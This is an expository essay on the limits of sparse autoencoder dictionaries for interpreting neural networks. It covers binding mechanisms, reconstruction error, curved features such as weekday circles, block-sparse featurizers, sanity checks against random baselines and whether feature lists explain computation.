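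Multiplying features together is the most demanding way to combine them for a dictionary. The outer product $xy^T$ is a matrix containing the product of every number in $x$ with every number in $y$. Since this matrix is too big for the layer, the network would store a compressed version. Each pair of features has its own direction, so $m$ features produce $m^2$ directions. The table below shows how many entries a dictionary might need if it lists the results of each rule separately.

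| How a network combines 1,000 features | Entries in a bare list |
|---|---|
| Adds them | 1,000 |
| Puts them in two slots | 2,000 |
| Puts them at the ends of a five-level tree | 32,000 |
| Multiplies them in pairs | 1,000,000 |

All these numbers are finite, but many of the pairs in the last row would be too rare for an SAE to learn. If "inspiring" and "architecture" each occur in one of every 1,000 texts and are independent, they occur together in one of every million. Wattenberg and Viégas see a possible sign of multiplied features in the dictionary for the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. It has separate entries for prepositions in scientific writing and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general entry for English prepositions. If researchers could factor such entries automatically, they could replace a long list with a much shorter one and a rule for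 combining its entries.

Splitting or absorption could produce the same prepositions, though, so they aren't strong evidence for multiplication. Direct evidence for it in modern networks is also scarce. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, but its results were mostly negative. They call their own arguments conjectural and often based on idealised cases.

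### How language models keep track of who loves what

Since then, researchers have tested binding directly in language models. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models lists of facts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", and asked questions like "Who loves pie?" Earlier studies, mostly with short lists, had suggested that models answer by position, first locating pie in the second fact and then retrieving the person in the second fact.

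To test this, the researchers ran a model on two prompts and copied the last token's activation from one run into the other, just before the model retrieved the answer. They designed the prompts so that different explanations predicted different answers. In one example, the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves.

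Suppose we copy the activation from the second prompt into the run on the first. If the activation contains a position, it points to the second fact, so the model should output "jam". If it contains the name in the question, the model should look up Ann in the original list and output "ale". If it contains a pointer to the answer, the model should output "pie".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 facts, position was reliable near the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers there came from neighbouring facts, and the models relied more on the name and the pointer. Which of these two mattered more depended on word order, because a transformer's activation for one token can't include information from later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activation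 for "Tim" can't contain "tea", so a model needs another way to answer "Who loves tea?"

They then combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the $i$-th item in the list:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the position $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on $i_P$. The other two terms apply only to the item the name picks out, $i_L$, and the item the pointer picks out, $i_R$. The researchers fitted the weights to results from a small Gemma model, covering all 8,000 combinations of the three positions. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual answers, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions from position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every item as equally likely.

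This is good evidence that part of a language model's grammar can be short. A few dozen fitted numbers describe how the model chooses among 20 items, whatever the names and foods are. But the researchers copied whole activations, so their results don't show whether an SAE would learn separate entries for position, name and pointer. The sentences also followed templates. When they added about 10,000 tokens of filler text, the positional signal nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first fact. A rule worked out on short prompts may therefore need changes for long ones.

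### When the features don't add up to the activation

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that the parts may not add up to the activation even when the grammar has put them in the right places, because the features a network uses don't have to form a dictionary for its activations.

His example is a model with features for 1,000 animals and for 50 attributes, such as furriness and size. The attributes span a 50-dimensional subspace of activation space, and each animal is a direction in that subspace, set by the attributes it typically has. Some parts of the model read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants, while other parts read the attribute directions, such as to infer that a furry animal could be a problem for someone with an allergy. Each of the 1,050 features is a single direction that a later layer can read with a linear probe.

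A two-attribute version shows the difficulty. Suppose furriness and size are perpendicular, and the "bear" direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. On a text about a bear, the activation is also $(0.6, 0.8)$. A probe for "bear" reads 1, a probe for furriness reads 0.6, and a probe for size reads 0.8. All three readings are correct, but we can't use them as the strengths in a dictionary, because the sum is twice the activation:

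$$1\,(0.6, 0.8) + 0.6\,(1, 0) + 0.8\,(0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6)$$

A dictionary can include all three directions and still rebuild the activation exactly if it halves their strengths to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, but then none of the strengths matches the value that the later layers read. Someone tracing the calculation would find that the part of the model that reads "bear" gets 0.5 from the "bear" entry, 0.18 from furriness and 0.32 from size. In Bushnaq's full example, every part that reads an animal would seem to depend on all 50 attributes as well.

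Leaving either set out of the dictionary doesn't help much. A simple fact about elephants involves 50 connections if the dictionary has only attributes, and the rule about furry animals involves 1,000 if it has only animals. Garg and colleagues distinguish between how a network writes features and how it reads them, which helps clarify Bushnaq's position. Bushnaq accepts that later layers can read all 1,050 features linearly, but denies that the activation is a sum over all of them.

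Critics reply that this model has no real concept of an elephant. If an elephant is just a sum of attributes, then an elephant and a rabbit with the same attributes would have the same activation. On this view, "elephant" is a combination of attributes, like "red triangle", and a good dictionary should contain only the attributes. Bushnaq agrees that the model can't represent an elephant without its attributes. But he points out that one could also call neurons the basic units of any layer, yet a description in terms of neurons hides most of what the network does. If part of a model specifically reads the elephant direction, an explanation needs to mention that direction.

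He expects basically the same problem even if animals are more than their attributes. For example, the model could use 100 dimensions, with 50 for the attributes and 50 in which each animal has its own random direction.

Another reply in the same discussion is that we should choose the shortest description separately for each input. For an ordinary bear, that is just "bear". For an unusually furry one, it might be "bear" at strength 1 plus "furriness" at strength 0.2. We could then keep both sets of features without counting anything twice.

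Bushnaq answers that the strengths would still be wrong, even with a perfect way of choosing the description. The activation for the furry bear is $(0.8, 0.8)$, so a later layer that reads furriness gets 0.8, not 0.2. For the ordinary bear, the dictionary gives furriness a strength of zero, but the later layer reads 0.6. Someone relying on the dictionary would wrongly conclude that nothing about the bear should trigger the rule about allergies.

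I think Bushnaq is right about this, but the dictionary still contains the information. The "bear" direction overlaps with furriness by 0.6, so a reader can calculate the correct reading for the furry bear as $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$. With 1,050 directions there are about 550,000 overlaps, which a computer can easily calculate. It is harder to know which directions the later layers read, because reconstructing activations doesn't reveal this. Bushnaq suggests instead breaking the network's weights into simple circuits, then collecting the directions that each circuit reads and writes.

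Bushnaq guesses that real networks very often behave like his example, because different circuits have no obvious reason to share one set of directions. But his example is hypothetical, and he doesn't measure how often this happens. If he is right, a finite list of features could still include everything the network reads, but those features couldn't also be parts that add up to the activation, which is what an SAE tries to learn.

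### Words that only exist in the prompt

A prompt can also introduce a new meaning. For example, a user might write, "In this game, a blicket is any red square that touches a blue circle." No dictionary trained beforehand could have an entry labelled with this meaning of "blicket". The same is true of a variable in a program the user has just written.

Whether this makes the dictionary incomplete depends on how the model stores the definition. The model might copy the meaning forward, so that the features labelled "red" and "square" are active wherever "blicket" occurs later. A reader could then understand the new word from existing labels, if the grammar distinguishes the red square from the blue circle. Or the model might store a reference that points to the definition without containing it. The best label for this would be something like "the first thing defined in this text", and the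 reader would have to look at the prompt to find out what that was.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues have evidence that language models use references of this kind. They repeated their copying experiment with a second prompt whose answer was "cod", a word that didn't appear in the original prompt. The model didn't say "cod" when they copied the activation from just before it retrieved its answer, but it did when they copied the activation from one layer later. So the model could say a word that wasn't in its prompt, but the earlier activation seems to have held only a pointer, which had nothing to refer to in the original prompt. If a dictionary entry captured that pointer, "cod" would be the wrong label for it, even if the entry was active every time the answer was "cod".

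References are a problem for dictionary learning if a model encodes them differently in each text. Feng and Steinhardt found that language models can link an entity to its attribute by giving both the same tag, called a binding ID. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that these tags only need to differ from one another within a text. They could be practically random across texts, and then there might be no consistent direction for an SAE to learn.

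The tags seem to be reusable, at least in small networks. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on sequences of arbitrary tokens. In one task, the network received an example of the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of a new example, which it had to complete. The tokens changed every time, so the network couldn't solve the task by memorising what each one meant.

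For each pattern, the researchers averaged the activations at the example's third token over 1,000 prompts. The difference between the two averages gave a direction for the token's role, A or B. They shifted the activations on new prompts along this direction without changing any tokens. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the network switched to the answer for the opposite pattern nearly every time. There are about $10^{16}$ ways to choose the four tokens in a prompt, but these two roles were enough to control the answer.

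Li and Webb found similar results in a binding task. The network saw two pairs of tokens, such as two names, each with a trait, and had to give the trait that went with one of the names. Switching the binding IDs changed the answer in 100% of cases, both in a transformer and in a simpler network without attention, the mechanism transformers use to move information between tokens.

These results suggest that a fixed dictionary could cover many features that a prompt creates. It would label the role, such as "member of the first pair", and the prompt would supply the content. Researchers could test such labels with the usual scoring method, because the language model that predicts an entry's activity is given the text as well as the label. But the networks were small, the prompts had only two pairs, and the researchers didn't train an SAE to see if it would learn the roles.

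Whether the networks used reusable role tags also depended on the training data. In one version of the pattern task, each token kept the same role throughout training. The networks still got nearly every answer right on similar prompts, but shifting the role direction had almost no effect. The networks had apparently learned which tokens went with which role, and those with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed the roles. So a model that handles new names correctly on familiar prompts may not be using reusable tags.

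A temporary variable can be harder to label than a new word because it may never appear in the text, as with Smith's loop counter. If a model carries a 1 while adding two numbers, the label for that 1 has to refer to a step in the calculation, whereas a label for "blicket" could refer to the prompt. A reader can understand that step only by knowing the other steps.

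## What do dictionaries leave unexplained, and can more entries remove it?

Dictionaries for language models leave out part of each activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of two standard designs on layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. With around 160 entries active at a time, the SAEs explained 80% to 89% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. Wider dictionaries leave out less, but widening may never remove all the error. Gao and colleagues found that a power law plus a constant best fit the errors of their SAEs, which means that some error would remain at any width. They suspected that activations contain something denser than sparse features, perhaps random noise.

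### How much error is too much?

Explained variance measures the size of the error, not whether the network needs the missing part. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) estimated how much error is tolerable in DINOv3, a vision model. They rounded its activations more and more coarsely and measured how well linear probes could still use them for three tasks. Image classification and segmentation barely suffered until explained variance fell to about 80%, but depth estimation needed about 90% explained variance to retain 95% of its accuracy. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance might therefore be accurate enough for classification but not for depth estimation.

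Rounding errors may differ from sparse autoencoder (SAE) errors of the same size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that substituting an SAE's reconstruction raised a language model's loss more than a random change of equal size did. In two follow-up studies, the gap disappeared when researchers moved the activation along the difference between two other activations instead of in a random direction. Moving in a random direction probably has little effect on the network's output. SAE errors therefore seem to be about as harmful as other changes along directions that the network uses, so we can't treat them as harmless noise.

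### Errors that a linear formula can predict

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the errors of several hundred published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They predicted each error vector by multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix $B$, which they fitted on 150,000 tokens and tested on another 97,000. The predictions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE, and about half overall.

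Missing entries would produce errors like this. In the two-number layer, a dictionary with only a "French" entry rebuilds $(3, 3.2)$ as $(3, 0)$, leaving an error of $(0, 3.2)$, the legal part of the activation. A matrix that deletes the first number and keeps the second would predict every such error perfectly.

The size of the error was even easier to predict. A linear formula explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length, and the paper's headline figure is over 90%. Missing entries could explain this as well. Suppose a dictionary lacks two features with perpendicular directions, each with a strength of either 0 or 2. The squared error is then 0, 4 or 8, which is always twice the sum of the two strengths.

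SAEs tend to make their reconstructions too short, but this shrinkage can't fully explain the errors that the formula predicted. The Gemma SAEs' reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, and an error caused by shrinkage is also a linear function of the activation. But such an error would point in the same direction as the activation, and the predicted errors had a cosine similarity with the activation of only about 0.5.

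Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different widths on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B. Multiplying a narrow SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a wider SAE's errors well, though less well when the widths were far apart. So the wider SAEs mostly had their largest errors on the same text as the narrow ones. This means that a narrow SAE, which takes less compute to train, can be used to predict roughly where a wider one will do badly. It also means that widening a dictionary reduces errors by a similar proportion throughout the text rather than removing the largest ones first.

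### The part that stays

After subtracting the linear prediction, Engels and colleagues were left with what they call the nonlinear error:

$$x - \hat{x} - Bx$$

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, this remainder stayed roughly the same size as the SAEs got wider, as long as the number of active entries stayed the same. In the other layers examined, it shrank somewhat with width, but there were too few SAEs to be confident about the trend. The linearly predictable part shrank, as we would expect if wider dictionaries were filling in missing features.

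If these trends continue, widening a dictionary for a middle layer will never remove the nonlinear error. It won't remove all of the linear error either, because the curve fitted to the total error levels off above the nonlinear part. These predictions are extrapolated from the widths available, so they are weaker evidence than the measurements. The nonlinear error fell when SAEs had more active entries, which suggests that sparsity limits these dictionaries in a way that width can't fix.

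To check that linear and nonlinear error differ, Engels and colleagues took an SAE whose two errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its labels were about 5 percentage points less accurate. These differences are small and don't rule out that the nonlinear error contains some ordinary features. Adding either error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that error's size, so both matter for those predictions.

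### Could a better encoder fix it?

An SAE can fail to rebuild an activation because it has no entry for a rare feature, its encoder activates the wrong entries, or the feature isn't a single direction. Adding entries clearly helps with rare features, though Templeton and colleagues' results imply that rarer features need larger dictionaries. It isn't clear that adding entries helps with the other two problems.

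Engels and colleagues tested the encoder by replacing it with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches the same dictionary for good entries one at a time for each activation. With the same number of active entries, the unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. The encoder therefore seems to be a minor cause of the unexplained variance. But a greedy search like this can miss the best combination of entries, and finding that combination is computationally intractable in general.

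The output of SAEs trained on the components that feed into the layer was more useful, predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. Other dictionaries therefore capture some of what one dictionary misses, but most of the error remained unexplained.

### Weekdays in a circle

The best-known features that aren't single directions are circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., ICLR 2025) reports circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in Mistral and Llama models. On the weekday circle, Sunday lies between Saturday and Monday. Each day is a position on a circle that takes up two dimensions, so neither dimension means much without the other.

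Since then, researchers have found many other curved features. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that a model's running count of its position in a line of text lies along a curve with two ends. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe curves for ages, temperatures and years in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Colours form a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. Mathematicians call smooth curves and surfaces like these manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues say the word is "partly hope", because nobody has shown that the shapes in real networks meet the strict definition.

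A smooth shape in a plot could come from choosing examples that vary smoothly. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between points, for example from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly along the way, so the positions between the named days affect what the model does, even though no word corresponds to them.

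To see what this means for a dictionary, take a circle of radius 1 and allow one active entry at a time. An entry can have any positive strength, so $n$ evenly spaced entries cover $n$ rays from the centre. The worst-placed points lie halfway between two rays, and the error there is

$$\text{largest error} = \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right)$$

Keeping this error below 0.1 takes 32 entries, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315. Each further digit of accuracy requires about ten times as many entries, and no finite number brings the error to zero.

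If two entries can be active at once, three entries pointing 120 degrees apart are enough to rebuild any point on the circle exactly. Two entries would be enough if strengths could be negative, but an ordinary SAE doesn't allow that. A curved feature can therefore still be reconstructed perfectly as a weighted sum of directions.

Accurate labels can still leave out how features are arranged. Suppose a network represents the seven days as evenly spaced points on a circle, and a dictionary describes them with three entries, the first pointing at Monday. That entry is active from Saturday to Wednesday, the second from Tuesday to Friday, and the third from Thursday to Sunday. Tuesday is 1.07 of the first entry plus 0.90 of the second. Labels listing these days would be accurate, and someone who also knew how strongly each entry was active could work out the day. But the labels don't show that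 the days form a circle. If the network finds the day two days after Saturday by rotating its position on the circle, a reader couldn't learn this from the three labels.

The standard training penalty favours adding more entries to the three-entry solution. A point halfway between two of these entries needs a strength of 1 from each, for a total of 2, while an entry pointing straight at it would need a strength of only 1. For weekdays, this process could stop at seven entries, each labelled with a day, but temperatures have no such natural stopping point.

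### What SAEs do with curves

A dictionary could cover a curve with a small group of entries that are active together, as in the three-entry example, or with many entries that each respond to a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues call the second arrangement tiling. They trained five kinds of SAE on the Llama layer and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each curve, they picked the most useful entries one by one and measured how much of the curve the chosen group could rebuild.

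The groups had to contain many more entries than the number of dimensions the curve occupied. Many entries responded to particular stretches of the curve, but the stretches overlapped, so the dictionaries followed neither strategy cleanly. For the curve of years, most SAEs had some entries that activated for years with a particular last digit and others that indicated the decade. A label such as "years ending in 4" would be correct, but it doesn't show that 1994 is next to 1995 on a curve.

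Curves could also explain some of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds. We can rotate the three entries on the weekday circle by any angle, and they will still rebuild it exactly, so two SAEs could learn different entries for the same circle. Consistent with this, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable entries changed direction from seed to seed but covered much the same region.

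Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble the curves after training. They used the Ising model from physics to estimate whether each pair of entries tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other entries. Entries that share a curve should be strongly linked in one of these ways. The method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The more obvious approach of comparing the entries' directions didn't separate the groups. Bhalla and colleagues still regard their method as a workaround, because many entries respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the links.

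When 32 entries tile a circle, the best linear formula would account for only about 0.3% of the squared error. This is because the error points one way just before each entry's direction and the opposite way just after it, switching back and forth 32 times around the circle. Allowing another active entry could remove the error completely. This fits Engels and colleagues' finding that the nonlinear error falls when SAEs use more entries at once, so curved features are a plausible source of that error.

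This explanation is incomplete, because the circle's error also falls with more entries around it, while the measured nonlinear error in the middle layers stayed flat as dictionaries got wider. Both could be true if most of the new entries in wider dictionaries are away from the circle, but Engels and colleagues didn't test this.

### Curves compete with rare features

When a dictionary gets wider, its new entries can cover rare features that it lacked or refine curves that it already covers. The loss determines which is worth more. With $n$ entries and one active at a time, the average squared error on the circle is about $\pi^2/3n^2$. If the circle is in use on a share $p$ of inputs, adding one more entry reduces the average loss by about

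$$\frac{2\pi^2 p}{3n^3}$$

A new entry for an ordinary feature that has strength 1 and occurs on a share $q$ of inputs reduces the loss by $q$. Another entry for the circle reduces the loss more until the circle has about $n = (2\pi^2p/3q)^{1/3}$ entries, where $p$ is the share of inputs that use the circle. For a circle used on 1% of inputs and a feature that occurs on one input in a billion, that is about 400 entries. In a layer with 10,000 such circles, the circles would get about 4 million entries before the rare feature got one.

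Surfaces need far more entries. For a shape with $D$ dimensions, the number of entries grows as $(p/q)^{D/(D+2)}$. With the same frequencies and the constants set to 1, a two-dimensional surface like the one for colour would need about 3,000 entries, and a three-dimensional shape about 16,000. These figures assume that only one entry is active per shape. If the SAE can use two active entries on the circle, it needs only three entries in total, and adding more has no benefit.

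*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines this effect of curved features on scaling. The effect is another reason for caution about a steadily falling loss, since some or all of the improvement could come from dividing known curves more finely, and the loss alone doesn't show how much. Templeton and colleagues' search for cities, elements and other named concepts is better evidence. Their wider dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet kept adding entries for rarer concepts, so the finer division of curves can't account for all the new entries.

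### Dictionaries of subspaces

If some features occupy several dimensions, a dictionary's entries could do the same. In the block-sparse featurizer of Fel and colleagues, each entry is a block of $b$ directions instead of one. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

where $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ is a list of $b$ numbers, and $S$ is the set of active blocks. In two of their three versions, only the $k$ blocks whose $z_g$ have the greatest length are active. The sparsity limit applies to the number of blocks, and within an active block all the numbers can vary freely, including below zero.

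A single block with two directions can represent the whole circle of weekdays. The length of $z_g$ shows whether a day of the week is present, and its angle shows which one. The label therefore has to give the angle for each day, instead of being a single phrase.

Reconstruction alone can't determine how large the blocks should be, because larger ones always do better. A single block with as many dimensions as the layer would rebuild every activation and explain nothing. Fel and colleagues therefore count the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Specifying what is active takes fewer bits with blocks. Choosing 10 out of 1,000 three-dimensional blocks takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 out of 3,000 separate directions takes about 239. But larger blocks need more bits for the numbers inside them. For DINOv3, the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions,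 and they were shorter than an ordinary SAE's. Even when the researchers allowed 16 dimensions, the blocks used about three on average.

Their clearest example is from InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that detect curved lines at particular angles. Both the neurons and the entries of an ordinary SAE divide the range of angles into slices, while one block covers the whole range. Three patterns, repeating every 360, 180 and 120 degrees, account for 89% of the block's variance, so its structure is more complicated than a circle. The 180-degree pattern explains why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

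Fel and colleagues also made artificial data by adding up known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. On average, a single block explained between 93% and 97% of the variance in the shape it matched, compared with about 53% for a single entry of an ordinary SAE. This comparison favours blocks because the data exactly follow the new method's assumption, and because one direction can't rebuild a circle however well the SAE has learned it.

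*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports less favourable results from an independent test. The test used 128 artificial features, half of them curved, with four present at a time. The featurizer had 256 blocks, each with enough dimensions for any of the shapes. The best block for each feature explained 77% of its variance on average. A single SAE entry explained 36%, but grouping the SAE's entries after training raised this to 65%. When some features tended to occur together, the grouped SAE fell to 59% and the blocks stayed at 77%.

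Some features were also split between two blocks, each covering different dimensions of the same shape, and which features split depended on the random seed. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, even when it matched the number of features. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem by making overlapping blocks compete during training, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. They also found blocks that had merged up to three single-direction features. Mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions should have prevented this, but none of the four training methods they tried put features into blocks of the right size. On real vision models, they found that most features were spread over several blocks.

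These results come from vision models and artificial data. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language poorly, because its features may be hierarchical or change over a text. Bhalla and colleagues' curves show that language models have features that would fit into blocks, but not how much of an activation those features make up. Blocks make a finite dictionary more flexible, since a single entry can cover infinitely many positions on a curve, but they also raise the earlier questions about splitting and size again.

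### Would a small error mean the right features?

Suppose wider dictionaries, better encoders and blocks reduced the error to almost nothing. Peng and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which an exact, sparse reconstruction identifies the true features. Real SAEs' reconstructions are far from exact, and Korznikov and colleagues tested what can be inferred from a moderately good one.

In one experiment, researchers created 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 features present at a time, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them with the correct width and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of the three had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design, which keeps only the $k$ largest feature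 strengths on each input, found 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth found 43% of the features and the others found between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This matches the order of learning that Peng and colleagues predict.

The artificial layer is unusually crowded, with only five dimensions for each active feature, while the Gemma layer has 2,304 dimensions, or about 14 for each of its 160 active entries. Crowding makes features harder to separate, although the fourth design's success shows that the layer contained enough information to do so. The explained variance was also lower than real SAEs achieve, so these results are little evidence of what a smaller error would mean.

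Korznikov and colleagues' results on SynthSAEBench, a more structured set of artificial data, partly address this objection. Three SAEs each explained about 89% or 90% of the variance, as much as the best of the real ones. The average similarity between a true feature and its closest entry was 0.64 for one SAE and about 0.49 for the other two. Dictionaries with similar error can therefore differ considerably in how closely their entries match the true features.

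Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. In one version, the entries' directions were random and stayed fixed while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's directions were random and the decoder learned. In a third, both learned, but each entry's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table shows results for one SAE design on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

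| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions near random | Directions random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one entry | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

One edit in the editing test aims to make the model place Paris in Japan while still having its people speak French. Guessing scores 0.5 on the concept test, so even the ordinary SAE is closer to chance than its raw score suggests. The two SAEs' labels were also similarly accurate, averaging 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the one with near-random directions.

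The partly random SAEs still have considerable room to learn, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any feature ($0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$). When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to a feature to about 0.31, the explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the concept score only fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. So the concept and editing tests do seem insensitive to whether the directions are right.

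Good labels are also less surprising when only the directions are random, because a label describes when an entry is active, and the trained encoder determines that. With a random encoder, only about 30% of entries had labels with accuracy above 0.7.

Ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance than the partly random versions in all 30 comparisons across three layers and two designs. They were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 and at editing facts in 20. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that SAEs learn nothing. They recommend reporting how far a new SAE outperforms the partly random versions instead of its score alone.

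Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs produce interpretable entries even for transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. This is probably because text itself has structure, and even a random network gives different words different activations. An entry for a particular word can therefore have an accurate label without reflecting anything the network learned.

Gerasimov and colleagues' results offer a partial answer. The entries they found in a random GPT-2 rarely reappeared with a new seed, while many of those in the trained model did. Checking whether entries reappear can therefore catch some spurious ones that have good labels. But it could also reject entries that describe something real. For example, the three entries on the weekday circle might point in new directions with every seed even if the network always uses the same circle.

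## Does a list of features explain how the network computes?

Suppose each layer of a network had a dictionary that reconstructed its activations exactly, with an accurate label for every feature. Researchers could then say what the network represents at each layer on any input. They still couldn't say how one layer produces the next, because that depends on the network's weights, which a dictionary of activations doesn't contain.

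### One label, three rules

Take two features, $a$ and $b$, that are each either on (1) or off (0). The next layer computes

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

If both features are on, $c$ is 1. Otherwise the sum is 0 or −1, so $c$ is 0. A dictionary for the second layer would have an entry for $c$, and anyone who read the passages on which it was active would label it "a and b", which is accurate on every text. But neither layer's dictionary lists the two weights of 1, the offset of −1 or the ReLU that together compute $c$.

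A reader also cannot infer the rule from the label. The table compares three rules that give the same result whenever $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1.

| Rule for $c$ | $a=1, b=1$ | $a=1, b=0$ | $a=0.6, b=0.6$ | $a=2, b=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+2b-3)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The last column matters because researchers often turn an entry up beyond its normal range, as Templeton and colleagues did when they set the code-error entry to three times its maximum. If someone doubles $a$ while $b$ is off, the first two rules switch on the "a and b" entry, but the third doesn't. Someone who had only the two dictionaries couldn't predict which would happen.

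We could try to add the rules to the list. With 34 million features, the width of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, there are about $5.8 \times 10^{14}$ possible pairs. Checking one pair per second would take 18 million years, and some rules will involve more than two features. Most pairs presumably don't interact, though, and a network couldn't store a separate rule for each one. A transformer layer does much of its computing in a block of neurons called an MLP. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, an MLP of the usual width has about 134 million weights, or roughly one for every four million pairs. The weights are therefore a much shorter account of the rules, but they are difficult to divide into parts that people can read.

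### Knowledge that has no entry

Smith doubts that a network has a feature for everything it has learned. He takes the argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representation, such as a formula in a spreadsheet cell, from tacit representation, where a system behaves according to a rule that is not stated anywhere in it.

Chess shows why tacit representation has to exist. Suppose a network always moves its knights legally by looking up a stored rule. It then needs a way to apply the rule to the board. If it looked up a second rule for that, it would need a way to apply that one too. At some point, it must have circuits that produce legal moves without looking up a rule. But a network could have only those circuits and no feature for how knights move, in which case even a perfect dictionary of its activations would have no entry for a rule it always follows.

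Smith's other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It might choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave better results on average. The choice has to appear somewhere as a number, but the system may not represent the reasons for it anywhere. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, so the example is only an existence proof. This possibility matters most for properties like goals. Many animals act as though they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, but they do so through many separate behaviours, without representing the goal anywhere.

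A regress with the same structure made Smith more confident in his criticism. If a network recognises Arabic with an "Arabic" feature, that feature might respond to Arabic letters or to Arabic grammar. The label fits both, but how the network detects grammar is much harder to explain than how it detects letters.

One reply is that the regress stops because a network has a finite number of layers. We can explain the Arabic feature in terms of earlier, simpler features, and those in terms of still earlier ones, until we reach the tokens. This seems right, so the regress isn't a problem for explaining networks in general. But every step in the explanation is a rule for computing some features from others. We need those rules to stop the regress, and adding entries to the dictionary doesn't supply them.

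Smith's loop counter could likewise have a label that describes its role, such as "the number of steps completed so far", but that label would help only a reader who knows the procedure's rules.

### When a label describes the input but not the job

Smith, adapting a slogan from Wittgenstein, says that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. While studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, he found SAE entries that the models seemed to use to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Judging by the texts that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset, many of these entries seemed to have a more specific meaning. A label based on those texts could be accurate and still leave out what the entry does when the model chooses between "is" and "are".

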